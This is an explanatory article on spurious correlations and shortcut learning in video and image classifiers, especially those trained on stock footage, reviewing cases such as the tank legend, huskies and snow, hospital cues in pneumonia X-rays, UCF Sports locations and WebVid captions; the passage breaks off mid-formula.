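# Spurious Correlations in Video Classifiers Trained on Stock Footage

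## What is a spurious correlation in a video classifier?

A video classifier is a program that assigns a short clip a label from a fixed list, such as "swimming", "playing violin" or "stressed employee". Engineers train a neural network to do this on clips that people have already labelled. Those clips could come from stock footage, which is video that someone films or collects to license to any buyer, and which buyers find through titles and keywords. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the clips and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the classifier. If nearly every training clip of a stressed employee shows a glass-walled office, a classifier can do very well on those clips by detecting glass-walled offices, but it will then mislabel a calm person in the same room. Most experiments on this problem use still images or research collections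 of video, and very few use stock clips.

### From frames to a label

Processing all the data in even a short video takes a lot of computation, so software reduces it to a smaller block of numbers first. *VICTOR* (2025), a paper on copyright auditing of video datasets, lists the usual steps: extract the frames, resize them, and keep a sample, which may be evenly spaced, random or dense. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi, Gao and colleagues fed their main network 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, or 602,112 numbers per clip.

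The backbone, the larger part of the network, turns that block into features, a much shorter list of numbers that summarises the clip. A smaller part, the head, turns the features into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Some backbones apply a convolutional network (layers of small filters that slide across an image) to each frame separately and combine the results over time. Others use filters that span several frames at once. Transformers, the most recent design, cut the clip into small pieces and compute how the pieces relate to one another. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) says they allow richer interactions between appearance and motion, but whether a particular transformer relies on motion still depends on its training.

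Training adjusts the network's internal weights so as to lower the average error on the labelled clips. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, the quantity to minimise is

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th clip, yᵢ its label, F the network and N the number of clips. The penalty ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single clip is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 costs about 0.05; a probability of 0.05 costs about 3. The formula contains the clip and the label and nothing else. It has no term for which part of the clip the label describes, so a network that arrives at "stressed employee" from the ceiling lights pays the same penalty as one that arrives at it from the person's face, provided both give the label the same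 probability.

### What a single frame gives away

A static cue is information that a single frame carries, such as a room, an object or a piece of clothing. The setting mostly stays the same while a behaviour unfolds, so a classifier can guess the label from one frame without any evidence of what the person is doing. The survey *SMART-Vision* (2025) describes single-frame networks that researchers use to measure how much appearance alone contributes.

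Choi and colleagues took a network trained only to distinguish kinds of places and trained a linear classifier on its features to name the action in UCF-101, a research collection of 13,320 clips in 101 action classes. Although the network had no training in human movement, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for random guessing. This figure probably doesn't measure the effect of setting alone, since features that distinguish places may also respond to people and equipment in the frame.

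Some static cues, called background cues, lie outside the person who performs the behaviour. Li and colleagues give the example of the golf course behind a golf swing. A network may label a clip "golf swinging" because of the grass when the person is only walking. Foreground cues are on the person or in the person's hands. Swimmers tend to wear swimsuits and cyclists tend to wear helmets, but people can swim or cycle without them, and someone can hold a guitar on camera without playing it. Foreground cues are harder for an engineer to deal with, because cutting a person out of the background does not remove the person's clothes.

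### The office example

In an invented example, a company trains a classifier on 1,000 clips. Of the 500 labelled "stressed employee", 475 show a glass-walled office and 25 show a home. Of the 500 labelled "calm employee", 25 show the office and 475 show a home. A rule that labels every office clip "stressed" and every home clip "calm", ignoring the person, is right on 475 + 475 = 950 clips, or 95%. The table gives the rule's score on two more invented sets of 1,000 clips, with the same labels and rooms in different combinations.

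| Clips | Stressed, office | Stressed, home | Calm, office | Calm, home | Probability of "stressed" given an office | Score of the room rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Rooms balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Pairing reversed | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 0.05 | 5% |

Neither the rule nor stress itself changes from row to row. The score is the share of clips that follow the training pairing. An average also hides where the errors fall. On the training clips, the rule gets all 25 stressed people at home wrong, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst) is 0% while its average is 95%. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in terms of error in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, noting that ordinary training minimises the average loss over all such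 groups and takes no account of the largest loss on any one of them.

The column of probabilities contains the formal core of the whole subject. The probability of the label given the cue is one number in the training data and another in the place of use. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, write this as a family of distributions, one for each setting D in which data might arise:

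p_D(label, cue, input) = p(label) × p_D(cue | label) × p(input | cue, label)

Only the middle factor has the subscript D, because only it changes between settings. The frequency of each label stays the same, and so does what a stressed person in an office looks like. How often stress and offices occur together varies, and by Bayes' rule that changes how strongly an office predicts stress.

Puli and colleagues also prove, for a small numerical family of this kind, that the best predictor for one setting can do worse in another than a predictor that ignores its input. The bottom row of the table shows a similar result, since always answering "calm" would score 50% there, compared with 5% for the room rule.

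The assumption that the last factor stays fixed may not hold for stock footage. An actor's performance of stress may well look different from an office worker's actual stress, so a classifier that had learned the performance perfectly could still fail on real people, even if it ignored the room. This failure would be different from one caused by relying on the room, but an engineer can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of the two has happened.

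### Shortcuts, and two kinds of test

The correlation is a property of the data. A shortcut is a property of the classifier: a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and still scores well on data like the training data. It's worth keeping these apart, because a lopsided dataset gives a network the opportunity to take a shortcut without making it certain that the network will. (Training often does favour the room when the room is the easier feature to learn.)

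*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the idea with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple three-layer network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched the category. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of its design, so the available shortcuts depend on the network as well as the data.

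Their two sets of test images correspond to the two tests that matter for video. A held-out test uses clips that the engineers kept out of training but took from the same collection. An out-of-distribution test uses clips in which the link between cue and label differs from that in training. The room rule would score about 95% on a held-out test, because a random draw from the same 1,000 clips would pair stress with offices about as often. The 50% and 5% scores are out-of-distribution results.

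### When is a cue just context?

A good classifier can use what surrounds a person as well as the person. A swimming pool is good evidence that someone is diving, and people use such evidence all the time. Choi and colleagues show a clip of a swimmer with the human figure masked out, and the action is still easy to guess.

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) removed the background from video clips and gave a classifier only the people. On a 50-class subset of Kinetics, a research collection of YouTube videos, accuracy fell from 49.93% to 23.46%. They attribute the loss to missing context, though imperfect removal of the background might account for some of it. The background could also mislead the classifier. On composite clips, which show a person doing one action against the background of another, the same change reduced the rate at which the classifier named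 the background's action from 23.42% to 2.09%.

The pool is useful context as long as diving and pools go together in the footage the classifier has to label. It becomes a spurious cue when someone dives off a pier, or stands beside the pool with a towel, and the classifier labels the clip by whether it shows a pool. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated still images of dogs. They accept that relying on context can be harmless, but call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to trigger a label when what the label names is absent.

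This test works well enough for clear cases, but a cue can cause errors without determining the label alone. In the invented office example, the room shifts the odds between the two labels by 19 to 1 in training (475 against 25). Suppose that a person's posture and expression favour "stressed" by 4 to 1 and look the same in either room. For a visibly stressed person at home, a classifier that weighs both pieces of evidence correctly by the standards of its training data will still favour "calm" by nearly 5 to 1. It uses the person's behaviour but still gets the label wrong because the 19 to 1 ratio doesn't hold in the new place. If the rooms there were balanced between the labels, the same posture and expression would favour "stressed" by 4 to 1.

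Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that the link isn't causal and arises either by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data. In 104 papers, the complaint was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, and some papers made both complaints. Other complaints were that a person wouldn't use the feature or that using it does harm. The statistical meaning would be a poor fit for video because a non-causal link can still be useful for prediction. High tides and bright nights, for example, go together because the moon drives both, and Bell and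 Wang point out that this link is stable enough to predict from.

Whether the pool is a spurious cue for diving depends on whether "spurious" means "irrelevant" or "fails to generalise". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the first definition: if the task is to recognise the dive itself, the water is irrelevant and its correlation with the label is spurious, even if it holds everywhere. The paper distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between divers and pools, from those created by data collection. The correlation between stressed employees and glass-walled offices is of the second kind if it arises mainly because producers like to film there. The paper also argues that the strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious, which seems right for the office. If all 500 stressed clips showed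 the office and all 500 calm clips showed a home, a classifier that relied only on the room would score 100% in training because no clip would contradict its rule.

The generalisation test is the more practical of the two for deciding whether a classifier is fit for use, but only if the evaluator specifies which footage it must work on. Bell and Wang note that no function can generalise to every possible distribution, so requiring a correlation to hold everywhere would make all correlations spurious. If a stock library used the office classifier to tag next month's uploads from the same studios, the room would probably still predict the label, and a buyer searching for "stressed employee" might even want the glass walls. If an employer ran the same classifier on video calls from people's homes, it would label employees calm even if they were stressed.

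## Which cases of shortcut learning in vision are documented?

Researchers have found unintended shortcuts in image classifiers and measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when the shortcut stops working. These cases are better evidence than the office classifier, which is invented, or the most famous story of a real classifier with the same fault, which is probably invented too. The research all used still images, such as web photographs, chest X-rays and pictures from wildlife cameras, and none of it used stock footage. Most of it dates from 2015 to 2020 and describes networks that are now several generations old.

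### The tank detector

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network gets every held-out photograph right, but on a new set it does no better than guessing. Someone then notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

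The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story of the tank-detecting neural net going back to 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. The tanks are in sunshine in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but under cloud in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version. Writers who cite a source cite a fairly recent retelling that can't be traced further back. Jeff Kaufman investigated the story separately in *Detecting Tanks* and found that the Dreyfus article calls it a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that same year in nearly the same words, but left out "legend".

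The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the talk in an email, which the LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces. Someone presented a network that could detect the tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, and he suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't claim that anyone tested this explanation.

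The essay suggests that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who developed a method for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong, because their processing removed the overall brightness of each picture. The Army agency that sponsored the project classified the final reports, so Kanal's group couldn't publish the results that might have ended the rumour.

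The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake, partly because engineers often vary the brightness of training images at random. That reasoning holds for brightness, but not for cues such as snow and water, which are still recognisable in a darker picture. Its other complaint, that people repeat a fiction instead of naming real failures, is reasonable.

### Huskies and wolves

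In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, to test whether people could spot the flaw. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of a network that Google had already trained. The classifier labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

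In the experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten photographs with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was right about all but two, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using the snow or the background. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the researchers' method for marking the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Only 3 students still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

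The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same ten photographs a second time. It is still decent evidence that trained people can see a shortcut's errors and miss the shortcut. It can't show how often classifiers learn such a rule by accident, because wolves and snow were perfectly correlated in the tiny training set. People often leave this out when they retell the case. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article that presents it as a network that had simply gone wrong.

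### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 categories of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches from the whole image. The network did far better on sheep, with an average precision (a score for ranking the right images first) of 74.04% against 49.58%. On horses, the scores were 81.60% and 80.45%, so the older design looked nearly as good, but its horse classifier had an unintended flaw.

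To find out which parts of an image each classifier used, Bach and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score for a label and works backwards through the classifier's calculations, dividing the score among the inputs at each step. It ends with a number R_p for each pixel p, and these numbers add up to the original score f(x) for the image x:

Σ R_p = f(x)

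The numbers form a heatmap when plotted over the picture. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's score came mostly from the water below the boat, while the network's score came mostly from the boat itself.

The heatmap highlighted the lower left corner of some horse photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) identified a source tag there, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs and set them apart from the other categories. The tag was there because, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), software had gathered the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

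A heatmap is fairly weak evidence by itself because it depends on the rules for dividing up the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs substantially lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them, which is the same kind of test as cutting out the tag.

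The edits show the cause for the photographs that the researchers changed, but not how much of the 80.45% depended on the tag, since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps and found that the classifier also responded to the horse and rider in some pictures and to wooden hurdles in others.

The deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the software padded the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The grouped heatmaps showed that the network used this padding to recognise some aeroplanes, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Inspecting the heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand had not revealed the problem.

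### Pneumonia and the hospital

Some of the clearest measurements of shortcut learning come from medical imaging. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

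Much of the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 may have come from identifying the hospital. Doctors had noted pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the lungs at all, has an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could recognise either hospital's X-rays more than 99.9% of the time. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped identify the hospital, but most regions of an X-ray were each enough to do so. On test sets from one hospital at a time, where this information is useless, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

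The drop in Indiana could still have had other causes, because the hospitals differed in their patients and in how readily they labelled an X-ray as pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with 10,000 from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of the total. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
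|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on held-out X-rays and the worse it did on X-rays from Indiana. The hospital plays the same role as the room in the office example, but Zech and colleagues varied the training data instead of the test data. Their study is stronger evidence than the Ferrari example because they changed the correlation itself and measured the result on whole test sets.

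The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced training set and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the set in the bottom row. The original network still had some use despite the shortcut. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone, although those differences may be noise. The clearest harm was that the 0.931 overestimated how well the network would perform in Indiana.

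Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from sources seen in training but poor on X-rays from new ones. They attribute the gap to differences such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position in it. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* cites another team's model that had learned to tell patients lying down from patients standing up, presumably because sicker patients were more likely to be lying down.

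### Animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three pictures of cows. A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach did not include "cow". These pictures are only an illustration, and the paper's measurements come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement.

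The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images from other days at those ten sites and on images from nine new sites. The classifier, which sorted images into 15 kinds of animal, misclassified 19.06% of the images from the training sites and 41.04% of those from the new ones.

The mix of animals was similar overall at the familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But a new site changes the camera angle and lighting as well as the background. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on images cropped to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Removing most of the background therefore helped at both, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. The remaining gap could come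 from the background left inside the box, the lighting or the angle. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it does measure how much worse a classifier performs in a new place, which is what a user would notice. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the collection to test classifiers for wildlife images.

### Pasted backgrounds

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the background by cutting the subject out of one picture and pasting it into another. Sagawa and colleagues did this in 2019 for Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. The water birds in the training images usually have water behind them, according to *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A classifier trained on these images relies on the background and makes mistakes when the experimenter swaps it, such as labelling a land bird over water as a water bird.

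Researchers deliberately built the flaw into Waterbirds, as they did with the husky classifier, so neither can show how common shortcut learning is. Waterbirds does let researchers control the cue, and its worst-group accuracy is easy to compute because it has only two kinds of bird and two kinds of background.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied the cut-and-paste method to ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then made versions of the images without the foreground object and versions with the object on a different background.

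Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone named the right class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds carry information about the class. Classifiers trained on whole photographs are a better test of dependence on backgrounds, because they can also learn from the objects. One of these, a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network), scored 96.3% on unaltered test images. It scored 89.9% when each object was pasted onto a background from another image of the same class, so the cutting and pasting itself lowered accuracy by about six points. It scored 75.6% on backgrounds from random classes, and this further drop of 14.3 points measures how much it depended on the background to indicate the class. For a ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet, the same drop was only 6.0 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference.

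"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" reports that for 87.5% of foreground objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class. An object counts even if only one background out of many succeeds, so this figure describes the worst case and is much higher than the error rate on random backgrounds. Backgrounds varied a lot in their effect, and the most misleading insect background led a classifier to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

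Among the networks of 2020, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at exploiting backgrounds and also less affected when the background changed. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky apply the same design to video with composite clips.

### SpuriVerse and vision-language models

Large vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Their training data are too large and varied to list the spurious cues in advance, so Yang and colleagues started from a model's errors. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then had GPT-4o pick out the errors that a spurious correlation might explain and propose the cue. This left 1,717 cases, of which human reviewers accepted 194.

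For each remaining case, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it. The 124 cases they kept make up the benchmark SpuriVerse.

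This last step changes the cue and measures the effect on the answer, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. But it is a loose filter. With ten pictures of each kind, 30 points is a difference of three pictures, and each case could pass on any of three models. Some of the 124 may have passed by luck.

Yang and colleagues used another OpenAI model to sort the cases into six categories and checked its labels by hand. In 37.1% of the cases, the model focuses on the most prominent thing in the picture instead of what the question is about. In another 33.1%, an object suggests the wrong answer because the two usually go together, as when the model answers that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. Some errors come from the background, as when the model answers that a person near a lake is wet. Others come from a misleading material or texture, or from a resemblance, such as between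 a mannequin and a person. Only two cases involve the positions of people or objects. Ski poles and lakes are visible in a single frame, so a video model that answers from the scene could make the same errors.

The best of 15 models answered 35.0% of the 124 original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 68.35% and 85.05%. This contrast exaggerates the weakness because GPT-4o had already got the 124 questions wrong, which also almost guaranteed its own low score of 17.26%. On the generated pictures with the cue, which were generally easier, scores ranged from 23.95% to 50.45%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

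Telling the models to look out for misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.13% to 41.94%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on generated pictures for about four-fifths of the correlations and tested them on the other 25 or so. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.20% to 78.40% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 41.60% to 80.00% for Llama-3.2-11B. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.20% to 67.20% for Qwen and from 73.44% to 56.80% for Llama.

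Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore dominant cues in general and attend to the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because they had relied on shortcuts there. But the models may instead have learned another shortcut. In the fine-tuning pictures, the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could do well just by avoiding the most obvious answer. This would work on new correlations of the same sort and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data gave Qwen 64.80% on the original SpuriVerse questions and 74.48% on ordinary ones, a compromise consistent with either explanation.

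## Why does stock footage tie a behaviour to its setting?

Several people shape a stock clip's label, and none of them has a reason to separate the behaviour from its setting. A contributor to a stock library picks a theme that buyers search for, stages it, films several takes, and uploads them with a title and keywords. Later, someone building a training set searches for the name of a behaviour and downloads the results. There is good evidence that titles mix behaviour with setting and that clips in one sports collection share locations, but there is less evidence on how contributors film.

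### From the shoot to the search box

In the office example, 475 of the 500 clips labelled "stressed employee" show a glass-walled office. Nineteen contributors could have produced all 475 by each filming 25 takes in one such office. If a twentieth contributor filmed the other 25 clips in another kind of room, the classifier's 500 examples of stress would reflect only 20 choices of room.

Repeated takes can produce a correlation between a behaviour and a room even if contributors have no preference for any room. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each shoot takes place in an office or a home. With 500 shoots of one take each, the share of clips showing an office has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 50%. With 20 shoots of 25 takes each, it is about 11 points. In a training set with 100 labels filmed the second way, about four would show the same kind of room in at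 least 75% of their clips by chance.

It's hard to say how often contributors upload such series. WebVid, a large collection of stock clips, has three clips numbered 99, 100 and 101 and captioned "Fireworks 2", "Fireworks 4" and "Fireworks 3", which look like one contributor's work. That is only a hint, but the UCF Sports collection, discussed below, is better evidence of repeated locations.

In *Frozen in Time*, Bain, Nagrani and colleagues (2021) released a version of WebVid with 2.5 million stock clips and their captions. One of their sample captions is "Billiards, concentrated young woman playing in club", which gives an activity, an expression and a place. Another describes a policewoman talking on a walkie-talkie and ends with "crime prevention", which is a theme rather than a visible action. A caption elsewhere in the collection begins "Tired at work, depression worker working on laptop"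 and goes on to mention a businessman, an office and overtime. Contributors have a reason to write like this, since each extra word gives buyers another way to find the clip. These examples don't show how many captions name a place.

A keyword search then selects clips that are mainly about the behaviour. If a contributor films someone worrying over bills at a kitchen table and titles the clip "family budget", a search for "stressed" will probably miss it, even though it would help weaken the link between stress and offices. Yoshikawa, Lin and Takeuchi (2018), in *STAIR Actions*, met a similar problem on YouTube. Videos there often show people entering or leaving a room, but hardly anyone tags them that way, so they had to commission their own clips.

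Search results also tend to share a look. In *Learning without Prejudice*, Rupprecht, Kapil and colleagues (2017) trained action classifiers on the results of web searches for each action's name. Google's image search usually returned a person in the centre of the picture against a uniform background, while pictures from Flickr had more natural settings. Rupprecht and colleagues call the bias from each provider's typical picture "source bias", and they mixed several sources to reduce it. They used web images and videos rather than stock clips, but some stock clips also show a person against a plain background. WebVid captions describe a doctor applauding in front of a gradient and a smiling businessman against a white background. Even a plain backdrop can become a spurious cue, because if most clips of applause have a gradient behind the person, the gradient predicts applause.

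Cleaning the search results can strengthen the link between behaviour and setting. Researchers often train a classifier on the raw results and use it to discard clips that seem not to match the label. Rupprecht and colleagues warn of "filter bias", the tendency of this process to remove correct but difficult examples. In the office example, a filter that had learned to identify stress by the room would discard the clips of the 25 stressed people at home and keep those of the 475 in offices, leaving no examples of stress outside an office.

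### Shared locations in UCF Sports

UCF Sports is a research collection of 150 clips in ten classes, including diving, golf swinging, horse riding and skating. According to dbcollection's catalogue page *UCF Sports Action*, the clips came from a wide range of stock footage websites, including BBC Motion Gallery and GettyImages. RPI's *Activity, Event and Action Databases* gives the same origin for a version with close to 200 clips and nine actions. Soomro and Zamir (2015), in *Action Recognition in Realistic Sports Videos*, describe the clips as coming from broadcast television. The most likely explanation seems to be that the stock sites were licensing old broadcasts, in which case both accounts are true.

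UCF Sports counts as stock footage because anyone could license it, but probably nobody staged a dive just to sell a clip of it. Researchers can use the dataset to study the effects of collecting clips from stock sites, but not the added effects of staging.

Lan, Wang and Mori (2011), in *Discriminative Figure-Centric Models for Joint Action Localization and Recognition*, noticed that many clips in some UCF Sports classes came from exactly the same location. This was a problem because researchers usually used leave-one-out testing on the dataset. They trained a classifier on 149 clips, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every clip. If the training clips include other dives filmed at the same pool, a classifier can label a diving clip correctly by recognising the pool.

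To reduce the overlap, Lan and colleagues set aside a third of the clips in each class for testing and trained on the rest. They compared their own method with a whole-frame baseline, which describes small patches of the video by shape and movement, sorts them into 4,000 types, and counts how many of each type the clip contains. A linear classifier then picks the action from the counts. The counts don't record where in the frame a patch was, so the baseline counts patches of water and patches of diver together. Their own method also uses these counts, but it locates the person in each frame and selects the parts of the surrounding box that best distinguish the action.

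| Method | Leave-one-out | One third held out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-frame baseline | 81.9% | 63.1% | 18.8 |
| Lan and colleagues' method | 83.7% | 73.1% | 10.6 |

Under leave-one-out testing, locating the person seems to be worth less than two points. On the split it is worth ten.

The fall of 18.8 points is only a rough measure of how much the baseline depended on the background. It may overstate the dependence, because the split left about 100 clips for training instead of 149, and a classifier usually does worse with fewer examples, whatever it relies on. It may also understate the dependence, because the split made shared locations less likely but didn't rule them out, so some of the 63.1% may still come from recognising a place. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

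Both methods lost the same number of training clips, but the baseline's score fell by 8.2 points more. This would be expected if the baseline relied more on the background, although it may simply need more examples. Lan and colleagues also tested a version of the baseline that counted only patches inside the box around the person, using the correct boxes even for the test clips. It scored 65.6% on the split, against 63.1% for the whole frame. With about 50 test clips, that difference is roughly one clip, so the background was no clear help to the baseline there. Lan and colleagues did not report a leave-one-out score for this version. That score would have been very informative, because removing most of the pool from the classifier's input should reduce how much it gains from training on clips of the same pool.

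Their other piece of evidence comes from a setting called C. A linear support vector machine, the type of classifier they used, chooses its weights w to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξₙ

where ξₙ measures how badly the classifier fits training clip n. With a small C, the classifier keeps its weights small and tolerates mistakes on the training clips. With a large C, it tries to fit every training clip, including whatever is peculiar to that clip. Under leave-one-out testing, the baseline's accuracy was 43.4% with C at 0.1, 46.6% at 1, 64.3% at 10, and 81.9% at both 100 and 1,000.

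Lan and colleagues conclude that the baseline did best when it was essentially memorising the training clips. Memorising wouldn't normally help with a new clip, but it does if the new clip shows the same place as an old one. This is plausible, but a classifier with a very small C may be too constrained to learn anything well, including actions, so accuracy would probably rise somewhat with C even without shared locations. Running the same test on the split could have distinguished the two explanations, since memorised places should be less useful there. The 81.9% is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best of five results on the clips used for scoring.

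The evidence that the baseline exploited shared locations is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The classifiers are also much older than current networks.

The location shared by clips of one action helps a classifier recognise that action only if other actions happen elsewhere. Lan and colleagues compare a diver, a gymnast on a high bar and a gymnast on a pommel horse. The background helps distinguish the diver from the gymnasts, but not the two gymnasts from each other. Similarly, an office background would not help distinguish stressed employees from calm ones if a stock library sold clips of both in that office.

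### WebVid and its watermarks

WebVid is far larger than UCF Sports and closer to what most people mean by stock footage. The 2.5 million clips in Bain and colleagues' version last 18 seconds on average and have captions of about 12 words. In their paper, Bain and colleagues say only that the clips came from the web. Willison (2022) loaded the list for a larger version into a database and found that all 10,727,582 links led to the stock library Shutterstock (*Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*). The clips appeared to be Shutterstock's free, watermarked previews. The dataset's maintainer later withdrew it after a cease-and-desist request from Shutterstock, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms (*WebVid Dataset*).

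Bain and colleagues used WebVid to train a retrieval model, which finds the video that fits a written description. The model turns each clip and each caption into a list of numbers, and training pushes matching pairs together and other pairs apart. For B clips with representations xᵢ and captions with representations yᵢ, half of the training loss is

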